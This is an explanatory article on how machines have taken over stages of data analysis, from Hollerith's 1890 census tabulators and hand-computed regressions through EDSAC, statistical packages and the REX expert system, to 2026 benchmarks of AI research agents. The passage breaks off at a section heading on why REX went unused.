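# How Soon Will AI Automate Data Analysis? History, Evidence and Forecasts

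## What does it mean to automate data analysis?

Data analysis is the work of using data to answer questions. A hospital analyses data to learn whether a new drug shortens stays, a central bank to forecast inflation, and a school to see which pupils need help. Machines have taken over this work in stages. They did the arithmetic first, then much of the programming, and in the 2020s systems built on language models began to choose methods and write up results as well. People disagree about how soon such systems will do most quantitative research without expert supervision. Some of the disagreement is about the technology, but much of it is about what "automate", "most" and "without supervision" mean, since the same forecast can come true under one definition and fail under another.

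### One small study in five stages

Suppose a lecturer wants to know whether hours of study predict exam marks. Her research has five stages, and she has to decide something at each.

She starts by framing the question. "Predict" might mean guessing next year's marks from next year's hours, or finding out whether an extra hour of study raises a student's mark. A survey is enough for guessing marks, but it can mislead her about the effect of an extra hour, since keen students may study more and also do well for other reasons. She also has to decide which exam she cares about and whether rereading notes on the bus counts as study, and no one could make these decisions from the data file alone.

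Next, she collects and cleans the data. She asks 120 students for their weekly study hours and matches the replies to exam records. Two students wrote "lots", one reported 200 hours in a 168-hour week, and eleven never sat the exam. She can drop all fourteen, but if the absentees were the ones who studied least, dropping them changes the answer. Real projects involve many such decisions. *Automating Data Science* (De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of tundra shrubs whose researchers had to merge in temperature records by place and date, reconcile misspelt plant names, and remove observations more than eight standard deviations from the mean, a cutoff someone had to choose. The paper also cites an estimate that such preparation often takes 80% of the human effort in a project.

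Choosing a method means deciding, for instance, whether to fit a straight line or a curve, and whether to account for last year's marks. A complete set of choices about data, variables, model and test is called a specification. A computer then does the calculations in a fraction of a second, though they were once slow to do by hand. Last, the lecturer interprets the result by judging whether the pattern is large enough to matter, whether it would hold at another university, and whether it justifies telling students to study more.

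Statistics teachers divide the work in much the same way. Leavy and Hourigan built lessons for 12-year-olds around a cycle of problem, plan, data, analysis and conclusion. Wild's *The place of data analysis in problem solving* traces this cycle to R.J. Mackay and W. Oldford in the early 1990s. It makes planning a separate stage and puts method and computing together. Wild also warns that data collected for another purpose are much cheaper and much less reliable, which applies to most of the files people now give to AI.

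### The regression, and what "significant" means

The lecturer's method is a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one or more other variables. With one variable the formula is

y = a + bx + error

Here y is a student's mark and x is weekly hours of study. The number a is the predicted mark for a student who does no study, b is the predicted difference in marks for each extra hour, and the error is the gap between the student's actual and predicted marks. The usual procedure, least squares, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. If a = 50 and b = 1.5, the predicted mark for a student who studies ten hours a week is 50 + 1.5 × 10 = 65.

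A different 106 students would have given a slightly different b. The standard error is the typical spread (the standard deviation) of the estimates that repeated samples of the same size would produce. If it is 0.5, the lecturer can report a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 marks per hour, because an estimate lands within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. To halve the standard error, she would need about four times as many students.

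Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a cut-off, usually 0.05. Etz's *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* quotes the American Statistical Association's definition of the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. The model usually assumes that there is no relationship between the variables being studied. A fair coin tossed ten times has a 22 in 1,024 chance, or about 2%, of landing on the same face nine or more times, so such a result would count as significant evidence against fairness. The lecturer's slope is three standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

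No mathematical result singles out 0.05 as the threshold for p-values. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar retell an exchange in which the statistician George Cobb asked why colleges teach 0.05 and why people use it. The answers were that colleges teach it because journals use it, and people use it because they were taught it in college. Much of psychology only checks whether p is below 0.05 and, if it is, declares the model of no relationship false. The Psychonomic Society's *The American Statistical Association statement on p-values* calls this practice bad science.

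Suppose the lecturer adds last year's marks to the regression and b drops to 0.6 while the standard error stays at 0.5. The slope is now barely more than one standard error from zero, so it is no longer significant. The computer did the arithmetic correctly both times, but the lecturer has to choose the regression that fits her question. The one without last year's marks is enough if she only wants to predict marks from hours. Including them brings her closer to the effect of an extra hour, though it still doesn't prove cause. The standard error reflects chance in which students she sampled, but not her choice of regression or students' errors in remembering their hours. If those errors account for a quarter of the variance in reported hours, a true slope of 2 will come out at about 1.5.

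De Bie and colleagues explain why machines took over computing and model fitting first. They sort the parts of a project by how precisely someone can specify the task and how much it depends on knowledge of the subject. In 2021 they expected working out which questions a dataset can answer to be the hardest part to automate, because it lacks the clear goal and measurable score that model fitting has.

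### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions and write code. On its own, it could explain to the lecturer how to run her regression. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs code, reads the output and decides its next step. Given the survey file, an agent might find the word "lots" in a column of numbers, write code to handle it, fit the line, see that the student with 200 hours is lowering the slope, and fit the line again.

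In *Data Agents*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) write this as (T, D, E, M) → O. The inputs are a task (T), raw data (D), an environment (E) such as a database or code interpreter, and one or more language models (M), and O is the output. They point out that errors in such a pipeline can spread unnoticed. If the agent turns "lots" into zero, every later step still runs without an error message, but the slope is wrong.

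A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. AA-AnalystAgent, for example, has models work from real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Because this score counts only questions answered correctly every time, a system with an independent 91% chance of getting any question right on any attempt would also score about 62%.

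### Capability, adoption and jobs

"AI has automated data analysis" can mean that a machine can do the task when someone tries it (capability), that people hand over the task in their ordinary work (adoption), or that the occupation is disappearing. People often move from one claim to another, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark deliberately measures capability rather than adoption. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note in *GDPval* that adoption is a lagging indicator, because electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Their benchmark covers 44 occupations that they class as predominantly digital, meaning that at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital. Up to 40% of such a job can therefore be work that the benchmark could not test. The management professor Ethan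 Mollick likewise observes, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs.

Automating some of an occupation's tasks can also change it without ending it. Anthropic's *Economic Research* considers what would remain of jobs if people stopped doing the tasks that its model Claude already performs. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. By 1999, computers had taken over the arithmetic in statistics, but there were still statisticians. That year, Wild and Pfannkuch wrote in *Statistical thinking in empirical enquiry* that technology was shifting demand for statisticians from operators of mechanical procedures to thinkers.

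### Degrees of supervision

Expert supervision means that a trained analyst sets, checks or corrects the steps of an analysis before anyone uses the result. Luo and colleagues grade it on a six-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. Applied to the exam study, it looks like this:

| Level | What the system does | What the lecturer does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Everything |
| L1 | Suggests code and answers questions | Runs and checks every suggestion |
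| L2 | Carries out a step, such as cleaning, and adjusts to the results | Designs the sequence of steps |
| L3 | Plans and runs the whole analysis from her question | Reviews the plan and the outcome |
| L4 | Finds a question in the university's records and answers it | Gives no instructions and checks nothing |
| L5 | Invents new statistical methods | Nothing |

*A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) describes the person's role along this scale as moving from doing, to supervising, to disengagement. Between L3 and L4, the expert stops both checking the answers and asking the questions. A lecturer who gives an agent her own question and uses the answer unchecked falls between these two levels. This case is the interesting one for most research, since somebody usually wants a particular question answered.

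AI companies use similar scales for their own research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from the research group Epoch AI, splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for automation. Anthropic adopted the scale and reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* defines this as the AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. An expert oversaw all of that 26%, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

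OpenAI's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern" should be read the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses the phrase to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully over six months involved at least one human intervention.

### A criterion that a test could settle

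The claim that AI can do quantitative research without expert supervision is too vague to check, but a test can replace it. An AI system and human experts get the same questions and data, and nobody corrects the system along the way. Other experts then judge whether they would accept each analysis, without knowing whose work it is. The system passes if they accept its work as often as they accept the human experts' work.

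GDPval comes close to this design. Professionals ranked unlabelled pieces of work on tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. In 2025, several model generations ago, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Ties count in the model's favour, so parity would require a figure above 50%, and the model fell a little short. The set-up had three weaknesses that matter for any successor. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes named itself. The prompts also contained the full context of each task, so the experts who wrote them had already done the framing. Models performed worse when given less context.

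AI's data analysis has to be judged against that of human experts, because reviewers reject human work too. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) had blinded experts judge whole manuscripts by its system, CoDaS. They recommended 2 for acceptance, 8 for minor revision, 8 for major revision and 3 for rejection. The success rate is 10% if only acceptance counts, 48% if minor revision also counts, and 86% if major revision does too. All four systems in the trial were AI, so we can't tell how an expert's manuscript would have fared with the same reviewers.

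Other tests measure whether the work would satisfy whoever ordered it. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that when judges assessed AI agents on freelance projects, including data analysis, the best agent produced work acceptable to a reasonable client 2.5% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models it tried on its own staff's tasks in November 2026 met its standard for an employee.

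A trial comparing the system with experts would need to be large. With 200 analyses from each and acceptance rates near one half, the standard error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a system that was really 5 points worse could easily look equal. Reviewers can also accept a well-presented mistake, so a careful trial would include some datasets with known answers that the testers generated themselves.

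### What "most" counts

Suppose the exam study takes 40 hours, 32 of them spent getting and cleaning the data, in line with the 80% estimate. An AI system that can choose the method, compute and interpret covers three of the five stages, but if those stages take 6 hours in total, it covers only 15% of the hours. A system that can only get and clean data covers one stage but 80% of the hours, and neither system can complete a study alone.

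The share of tasks automated also depends on what counts as one task. For its 26% figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 pieces of work and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. Counting data cleaning as ten tasks and interpretation as one would change the percentage even if no system had improved.

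Estimates of automation also vary with the length and type of task. In a November update to its September figures, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By type, the unaided success rate was 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Someone could therefore cite the 58% to claim that AI agents already do most analysis tasks at OpenAI, or the 35% to deny it.

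Counting whole studies sets the hardest standard, because every stage has to be right. If a system gets each of the five stages right 80% of the time, and failures are independent, it gets 33% of studies right. To get half of them right, it needs about 87% at every stage. Independence is a crude assumption, because failures probably cluster in the difficult studies, which would leave more of the easy ones free of errors, and an agent can sometimes catch its own earlier mistake. Still, counting whole studies best fits the word "research", since readers use the finished result and one bad stage can spoil it. Counting hours is better for anyone asking what will happen to analysts' jobs.

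## How did machines take over statistical arithmetic and programming?

Machines gradually took over the computing stage of data analysis. Electric counters took over large-scale counting in 1890. Over the next seventy years or so, desk calculators and then electronic computers took over the arithmetic, and from the 1960s statistical packages took over most of the programming. Each change made its task many times faster, but whole studies sped up much less because people still had to prepare the data and decide what to compute.

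### Counting the 1890 census

The 1880 census recorded the marital status of 50 million people, but the US government had no practical way to count the answers. In *The Electrical Tabulating Machine*, an 1894 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, Hollerith recalled that until 1890 the country did not know what share of its people were single, married or widowed. Combinations of answers were even harder to count. A table of twenty age groups, two sexes and twenty birthplaces has 800 boxes, and a clerk has to find the right one for every person.

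Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on the 1880 census, designed a system that recorded each person on a card with 288 positions. A hole in one position meant "white", a hole in another meant a certain age group, and so on. An operator put the card in a press and pulled down a handle, which lowered spring-loaded needles. Wherever the card had a hole, a needle passed through into a small cup of mercury and closed an electric circuit that advanced a counter by one. Relays let the machine count combinations, such as men in one age group. Similar circuits opened the lid of one compartment in a sorting box, so the operator could file the card there for the next count.

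In 1888, the census office held a competition using 1880 returns from four areas of St Louis. According to the Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*, Hollerith's system took 72.5 hours to get the data onto cards and 5.5 hours to tabulate them. One rival took 100.5 and 55.5 hours for the two stages, and the other took 144.5 and 44.5. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) describes what is probably the same test, though it gives the date as 1889, and reports a rate of 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds. Hollerith's system tabulated the data eight to ten times as fast as its rivals, but finished the whole job only 2 to 2.4 times as fast because punching cards took 93% of its 78 hours.

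The same held for the census itself. A clerk could punch about 500 cards a day, so punching the 62 million cards Hollerith reported would have taken 124,000 working days, or a year's work for more than 400 clerks. The saving was still large. Smithsonian Magazine's *Herman Hollerith's Tabulating Machine* reports that experts had expected the 1890 tabulation to take 13 years without the machines, and that the work finished ahead of schedule and under budget.

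The tabulator could only count, by moving a dial forward one step at a time. It could not subtract, multiply or divide. To catch some mistakes, Hollerith wired the press so that it would not register a card for a foreign-born man over 21 with no citizenship entry, but it still counted a card that wrongly said "citizen". Wiring could not correct bad answers either. At the same 1894 meeting, the census statistician William Ogle complained that the 1891 returns showed more employers than employees in some English trades, because people had ticked the wrong boxes or several at once.

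### One regression by hand

The first tabulators were no use for regression because it requires multiplication. A version of the lecturer's exam study from the previous section with only three students shows the arithmetic. They study 2, 4 and 6 hours and score 52, 57 and 59, so the averages are 4 hours and 56 marks. Their hours differ from the average by −2, 0 and 2, and their marks by −4, 1 and 3. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 8 + 0 + 6 = 14. Squaring the differences in hours and adding the squares gives 8. The slope is 14 / 8 = 1.75 marks per hour.

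Suppose a study has 50 observations, five explanatory variables and one outcome. Least squares needs the sum of squares for each of the six variables and the sum of products for each of the 15 pairs, which makes 21 sums. Each sum has 50 terms, so someone has to do 1,050 multiplications.

Nordhaus puts the time a person needs to multiply two five-digit numbers with pencil and paper at 80 seconds, and the time to add them at 7 seconds. At those rates, the 1,050 multiplications take 23 hours and adding up the products takes another two. A desk calculator did the multiplying, but someone still had to key in every number and write down every result. In *From Computors to Computers*, a history of computing in economics at Cambridge, Cheng quotes a 1953 estimate for a similar job: a person with an electric desk machine would probably need about 75 hours to compute 55 weighted sums over 40 observations.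 That is 2,200 products at about two minutes each, so 1,050 products would take 36 hours. The weights required extra multiplication, so an unweighted regression might take half as long, which puts the job at somewhere between two and five working days.

The Cambridge figure of two minutes covers a whole job, while the 80 seconds by pencil is for a single multiplication with no breaks or mistakes, so the two aren't directly comparable. The Cambridge figure may also be too high, because it came from three economists who were explaining the advantages of an electronic computer. Still, an older figure also suggests that the work was slow. Cheng cites a 1929 report that an experienced worker needed eight hours for a four-variable regression that fitted curves to only 30 observations.

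Once the sums were done, finding the five unknown coefficients meant solving five equations. This took about 65 more multiplications and divisions, far fewer than the 1,050 for the sums, but each step used the results of earlier ones, so an early slip spoiled everything after it. Checking could double the work. The statistician James Durbin, who worked at Cambridge in the late 1940s, tried to have every calculation done twice. He admitted that this was boring for the women who did the calculations, and he and his colleague Geoffrey Watson had to do some of the checking themselves.

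Because the arithmetic took so long, researchers could easily drop a variable but had to think hard before adding or transforming one. Dropping a variable required no new sums, only solving the equations again. Adding a sixth explanatory variable required seven new sums, or 350 multiplications, which took another 6 to 12 hours at the Cambridge rate. Replacing income with its logarithm required six new sums.

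For comparison, Nordhaus reports that a 1.7 GHz Dell computer of the mid-2000s did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. At that rate, 1,050 multiplications would take less than a millionth of a second.

### The computing room at Cambridge

Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" usually meant a person, most often a woman, who did calculations for a living. Cheng's history traces this work at Cambridge's Department of Applied Economics, founded in 1946 under the economist Richard Stone. In 1947 the department's computing room had four human computers and six electric calculators. Durbin remembered eight or ten young women at the machines and an older supervisor.

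Its first regression machine was analogue. Guy Orcutt, an American economist, built a "regression analyser" about the size of a large table radio and brought it to Cambridge in November 1946. The machine turned numbers on punched cards into electric currents and combined the currents, and the operator read the result from a meter. It could solve a simple regression in 40 to 50 seconds, but it handled at most three series of 30 observations each, and every card took four or five minutes to punch.

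Having the analyser made Orcutt want more human computers. He had found a pattern in economic data and wanted to know how often it would appear by chance, which meant correlating many artificial series. The analyser could do the correlations, but someone had to construct the series first. He asked a research institute in London to lend him its human computer, Miss Potter, and she came to Cambridge. Watson also recalled that the department's analogue equipment had reliability problems.

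Unlike the desk machines, EDSAC, the electronic computer that Cambridge's Mathematical Laboratory switched on in May 1949, held its instructions in memory along with the numbers. It could therefore carry out a long series of steps, and repeat them until some condition was met, without anyone pressing a key in between. An addition took 1.5 milliseconds and a multiplication 6. The economists Alan Brown, Hendrik Houthakker and Sigbert Prais compared it with the desk machines on the 55 weighted sums. EDSAC took 7 minutes and the desk machines took 75 hours, so EDSAC was about 640 times as fast. In the same year, *Automatic Computing Machinery* (1953), a column edited at the US National Bureau of Standards, put another machine, the Circle Computer, at several hundred times the speed of a person.

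But a person also had to spend about four hours punching the numbers onto paper tape and checking them. Human labour fell about 19-fold, from 75 hours to 4, and preparing and checking the data took 97% of the time on the new method. Multiplication took only about 13 seconds of the 7 minutes, since there were 2,200 multiplications at 6 milliseconds each.

Even so, the change was large enough to alter research. In its *Third Report* (1954), the department wrote that a few hours on EDSAC could replace several weeks at the desk machines. Once the basic data series were ready, the department could finish analyses of up to thirteen variables within a day, and test several hypotheses "at little extra cost".

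At first the economists wrote their own programs. EDSAC did regressions a piece at a time, much as the women with desk machines had done, so nobody could feed in data and get coefficients back. In 1956 the department hired a programmer, Lucy Slater, a mathematician who said she knew little or nothing about economics. Slater (2004) describes the regression program she wrote with the economist Michael Farrell as the first econometric software package. A later version, REG I, accepted up to 11 variables and any number of observations. It could take logarithms, apply weights and print the coefficients directly.

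Entering data remained slow. One of Slater's assistants spent a whole day punching a tape, because she had to punch the data twice and run both copies through a machine that stopped wherever the holes differed. Slater then ran the job at night.

### Waiting for the mainframe

Few places had an EDSAC. Goldberger (2004), who built an early model of the US economy with Lawrence Klein, recalled that economists generally had only desk calculators for computing regressions throughout the 1950s and into the early 1960s. Another memoir, *Memories of Monroe*, recalls that in the early 1960s an economist could either learn to program and use a computer, or spend perhaps the same amount of time doing the calculation the old way. An electronic computer therefore hardly saved time on a single regression, but it did on the second and third, once the economist had learned to program.

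*It's computers, stupid!* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2017) describes an early shift to machine computation at Iowa State University. The university installed an IBM 650 in 1956, and after an upgrade in 1959 multiple regression became "almost a free good" compared with before.

Analysis by computer was still slow. By the late 1960s a typical researcher shared one mainframe with the whole university, including the payroll staff. Cucina and Bowling (2016) interviewed nine psychologists about this period for *Data Analysis "Back in the Day"*. A researcher typed data and instructions onto cards, carried the deck to the computer centre, and waited while operators worked through the queue. The printout could take 24 hours in one interviewee's experience and two weeks in another's. A mistake in the instructions could produce a printout with only an error message, and the researcher then had to resubmit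 the job and wait again. Organisations that rented time on someone else's mainframe could pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a large analysis.

A researcher gets five attempts in a working week at one run a day, but only 26 in a year at one run a fortnight. The computing was quick in both cases, so a faster processor would have helped very little. Giles (2016) passes on a similar story in *Econometric Computing in the Good Ol' Days* from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which until about 1967 sent its regressions by messenger to the aircraft maker McDonnell-Douglas and collected the output a couple of days later.

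### What packages replaced, and what they left

In the 1960s, a researcher who wanted to run a regression needed a program to read each variable from the right columns of the punched cards, form the sums, solve the equations, work out standard errors and print everything with labels. Debertin (2013), in *A Brief Introduction to the History of Computing in Agricultural Economics*, describes writing such programs in Fortran as a doctoral student at Purdue University in the early 1970s. Even sorting a dataset required code, and the department employed programmers whose main job was to help staff and students write it.

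With a statistical package, one person wrote a program and thousands of others could run it with a short command. BMD, a collection of programs for medical researchers, came out of the University of California, Los Angeles in the first half of the 1960s. Cucina and Bowling date SAS to 1966 and SPSS to 1968. SAS began at North Carolina State University, where, according to Debertin, professors donated code for new methods and each method became a "procedure" that users could adjust through a few options. The original version ran only on IBM computers, so Purdue, which had another maker's machines, could not use it. Slater faced a similar problem at Cambridge, where she had to translate the department's programs every time the university replaced its computer.

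Later packages removed these barriers. John Chambers and colleagues at Bell Laboratories began the S language in 1976, with the aim of letting people explore data interactively instead of submitting a job and waiting. In the early 1990s Ross Ihaka and Robert Gentleman, two statisticians in New Zealand, started R, a free language modelled on S. Python, a general programming language, gained libraries for the same work from the late 2000s, including pandas for handling tables and statsmodels for regression. In R, the lecturer can now type:

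`lm(mark ~ hours + last_mark, data = exams)`

In an R model formula, the outcome goes to the left of the tilde and the explanatory variables go to the right. R sets up the equations, solves them and returns the coefficients, and one more command gives the standard errors and p-values. R still passes the arithmetic to a Fortran routine.

That command replaces the programmer, the human computer and the keypunch operator. The lecturer still has to choose the variables and the shape of the fitted line, and the package can't determine which regression suits her question.

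Packages also make some choices by default. SPSS, SAS and R all leave out any student with a missing value unless the user says otherwise, so the analysis excludes the eleven who never sat the exam. Because one student answered "lots", R will normally read the whole column of hours as text. It will then run the regression without an error message, treating 5 hours, 6 hours and "lots" as unrelated categories and estimating a separate effect for each. Users will notice only if they read the output and see dozens of coefficients where there should be one.

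At the London School of Economics, Denis Sargan, David Hendry and others wrote programs that included many tests of whether a model was well specified, because they thought economists should run such tests. The researcher still chose the model and decided what to do when a test failed. Serious attempts to make software choose the method came in the 1980s.

### Wrong answers from working programs

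Computers made fewer slips than people, but their rounding could make results badly wrong. In 1967 James Longley, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, published a test of regression programs in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. He used annual US employment figures from 1947 to 1962 and six explanatory variables, including national output, the adult population and the year. He calculated the regression on a desk calculator, keeping many digits, and ran the same data through programs that researchers were using. The programs disagreed with his answer and with one another, and some of their coefficients had few or no correct digits.

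One of Longley's variables, the year, is enough to show how this happens. Least squares needs the sum of squared differences from the average year, which is 1954.5. A common shortcut was to square the years as they stood, add them up, and then subtract 16 times the square of the average:

61,121,464 − 61,121,124 = 340

The answer is right, but it depends on the last few digits of two large numbers. A program that keeps six significant digits stores them as 61,121,500 and 61,121,100 and gets 400, which is 18% too high. With five digits it gets zero, and any later step that divides by this number fails. Subtracting 1954.5 from every year before squaring avoids the problem. The two formulas are algebraically equivalent, but the second works with small numbers and gives exactly 340 even with five digits.

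Longley's full problem was worse because output, population and the year rose together, with correlations above 0.99 between them. To separate their effects, a program has to subtract nearly equal numbers repeatedly as it solves the equations, and it loses digits each time. Slater had met the same difficulty on EDSAC in about 1953 and dealt with it by storing numbers at double length.

Modern packages carry about 16 digits and use methods that avoid the subtractions that lose the most precision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes certified answers for Longley's data and other test problems so that developers can check their programs. Users in 1967 had no such help, and a wrong coefficient looked just like a right one on the printout. Longley could tell them apart only because he had done the regression by hand.

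### The price of arithmetic

Nordhaus compiled speeds and costs for more than 200 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1 and measured what it cost on each device to do the calculations that person could do in a million seconds, or about 278 hours. The figures below are medians for each period, in 2006 dollars.

| Period | Speed (person = 1) | Cost of 278 hours' hand calculation |
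|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | $458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | $26 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | $0.76 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | $0.034 |
| 1970s | 75 million | $0.0006 |
| 1980s | 150 million | $0.00005 |
| 1990s | 40 billion | $0.00000002 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | $0.0000000001 |

Nordhaus's table lists the 1950s cost as $76.40, but the yearly rates of decline he calculates from it fit only if the figure is $0.764, so the decimal point must be misplaced.

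Mechanical calculators cut the cost of arithmetic only about fivefold compared with hand calculation. The cost began to fall steeply around 1945 with electronic machines, and by 2006 it had fallen about seven-trillion-fold in total. Nordhaus warns that his figures from before 1945 are subject to large errors, but even a threefold error would not change this pattern.

The series covers the cost of calculating, and for the modern period it leaves out software. It also leaves out the researcher's time, which is why the price of arithmetic could fall seven-trillion-fold without the price of a study falling nearly as much. If computing takes 75 hours of a 200-hour project, making it instantaneous and free still leaves 125 hours of work.

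### What happened to the human computers

The number of people in Cambridge's computing room rose before it fell. There were four human computers in 1947 and six in the early 1950s, when EDSAC was already running. In 1964 the department had sixteen computing staff, though that count may include programmers. In 1974, after moving its programs to a new IBM mainframe, it cut what it now called data processing staff from five to three. The unit's budget stayed the same, so Cheng infers that average pay rose.

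The women's work had changed long before their numbers fell. As machines took over the sums, the women spent more time punching, checking and arranging data, and the amount of data grew. One survey that the department analysed covered 10,762 households, far too many for desk calculators. The later decline was due partly to computers and partly to the department's move away from econometrics after Stone stepped down as director in 1955.

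The first generation of machines created work for people who prepared data and wrote programs. Cucina and Bowling note that keypunching quickly became a job of its own, and Slater recalled that posts such as systems analyst had not yet been invented when Cambridge hired her. She stayed until 1982, and Stone said that she should have had a share of his Nobel prize. Later machines removed much of this work too. Keypunching disappeared, as the calculating room had, once researchers could type data in at a terminal. The whole cycle took about thirty years at Cambridge.

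### More analysis, and more chances to find something

Cheaper computation led to more of it. In 1894 one of Hollerith's listeners, Noel Humphreys, predicted that the machines would allow an immense increase in valuable statistics without a corresponding increase in cost. The 1890 census filled 25 volumes, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000. That share would have shrunk if people had only wanted the same calculations at a lower price.

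Individual studies also grew. Prais and Houthakker used EDSAC to study how family spending changes with income. They fitted five forms of curve and chose one for most goods and another for most foods. By hand, each new form would have meant taking logarithms or reciprocals of the data and redoing most of the sums.

Economics shifted most towards data work between 1983 and 1993, just as personal computers became common, but Backhouse and Cherrier argue that computers explain too little of this change. Two of the most computationally demanding kinds of modelling in the 1960s and 1970s, one of them large models of whole economies, lost favour just as computers became able to handle them. Economists turned instead to quasi-experimental methods, which look for situations where chance or policy has treated similar people differently and often need little computing. Cheap computers helped these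 methods mainly by making it possible to collect and store large datasets. The questions economists asked and the evidence they accepted had changed for other reasons.

Scarcity had also imposed some discipline. Several of Cucina and Bowling's interviewees said that researchers used to think carefully about an analysis before submitting it, because they could not simply play around with alternatives. These are recollections of people's own early careers, so nostalgia may color them, but the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a researcher tests 20 unrelated variables with no real effect, each at the usual 0.05 threshold. The chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If each regression took 18 hours on a desk calculator, the 20 would take nine working weeks, and few people would have tried. A laptop runs them almost instantly. In practice, regressions on one dataset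 overlap, which usually makes the chance of a false finding lower than 64%, but it is still well above the 5% that the published p-value suggests.

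## What did expert systems and AutoML take over, and what did they leave?

Statistical packages let people run analyses they did not understand. In the 1980s some statisticians tried to solve this problem with expert systems, programs meant to give the advice a statistician would. In the 2010s computer scientists developed AutoML, or automated machine learning, which searches for the model and settings that give the best predictions on a given table of data. Most expert systems were never used outside the laboratory, whereas AutoML came into wide use. Both automated parts of choosing a method, but someone still had to frame the question and prepare the data.

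### What statisticians expected in the 1980s

Hand argued in *Expert Systems in Statistics* (1986) that software that is easy to use is also easy to misuse. For example, if a user gave each religion in a town a code number and asked for the total, the packages of the time would add up the codes. He estimated that a consultant statistician takes about ten years to train, and he thought that putting statistical expertise into computers was the only way to prevent widespread misuse.

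Hand divided a consultant's work into refining the research question, choosing a technique, applying it and interpreting the results. He advised builders of expert systems to start small, usually with just one of these tasks. He also noted that novices want guidance and explanations at every step, while professionals want occasional reminders and the power to overrule the program.

A year earlier, Gerald Hahn, another statistician, thought that programs for looking up statistical advice were already feasible, and that building guidance into packages was difficult but worthwhile. He expected automating the whole consultation to be hardest, and saw the best prospects in modules for narrow topics. Dami and Vella's *Expert Systems in Statistics* quotes his view that the trend towards more intelligent systems was nonetheless "inevitable".

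### How REX analysed a regression

William Gale and Daryl Pregibon of Bell Laboratories began building REX (Regression EXpert) in late 1981. Pregibon supplied the statistical knowledge, and Gale turned it into a program that did its calculations in the S language. Bell Labs' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (1986), explains that untrained people could not use statistical packages safely because they did not know how real data differ from textbook examples or how to handle the differences.

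Gale, in *Statistical applications of artificial intelligence and knowledge engineering* (1987), compares the method to medical diagnosis. Each assumption of regression that might fail is like a possible disease, a test result is like a symptom, and a change to the analysis is like a treatment. The user had to supply the data and already know that they wanted a regression. REX asked how thorough the analysis should be and then went through these steps:

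1. It took the data as given and assumed a straight line fitted by least squares.
2. It checked each variable for superficial problems.
3. It checked whether the outcome changed in a straight line with each explanatory variable.
4. It checked the regression's errors, which statisticians call residuals.
5. When a check failed, it looked for a change to the data, the model or the fitting method that would solve the problem, and suggested it to the user.
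6. It stopped when it had solved every problem, or when it met one it could not fix in a way the user would accept.

Suppose four students in the lecturer's exam study work 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours a week and score 50, 56, 62 and 68. Least squares gives the line 50 + 2.4 × hours, which predicts 52.4, 54.8, 59.6 and 69.2. These predictions are too high at both ends and too low in the middle, which suggests that the true relationship is a curve. Each doubling of hours adds 6 marks, so if hours are replaced with their base-2 logarithms (0, 1, 2 and 3), the line 50 + 6 × log₂(hours) fits all four marks exactly. A program working as REX did would detect the curve, try the logarithm and propose it.

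The user could ask what a term meant, what a test did or why REX suggested a change. Gale found that graphs convinced people more than explanations in words. At the end, REX produced a four-page report in English on the data and the results.

A regression can pass all these checks and still be the wrong one for the question. The lecturer's regression, for example, might pass with or without last year's marks. Hand observed that REX reflected a particular view of data analysis, in which the analyst finds and fixes problems until none remain. He doubted that all statisticians would accept this view, and thought it especially foreign to the behavioural sciences.

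### Why nobody used REX

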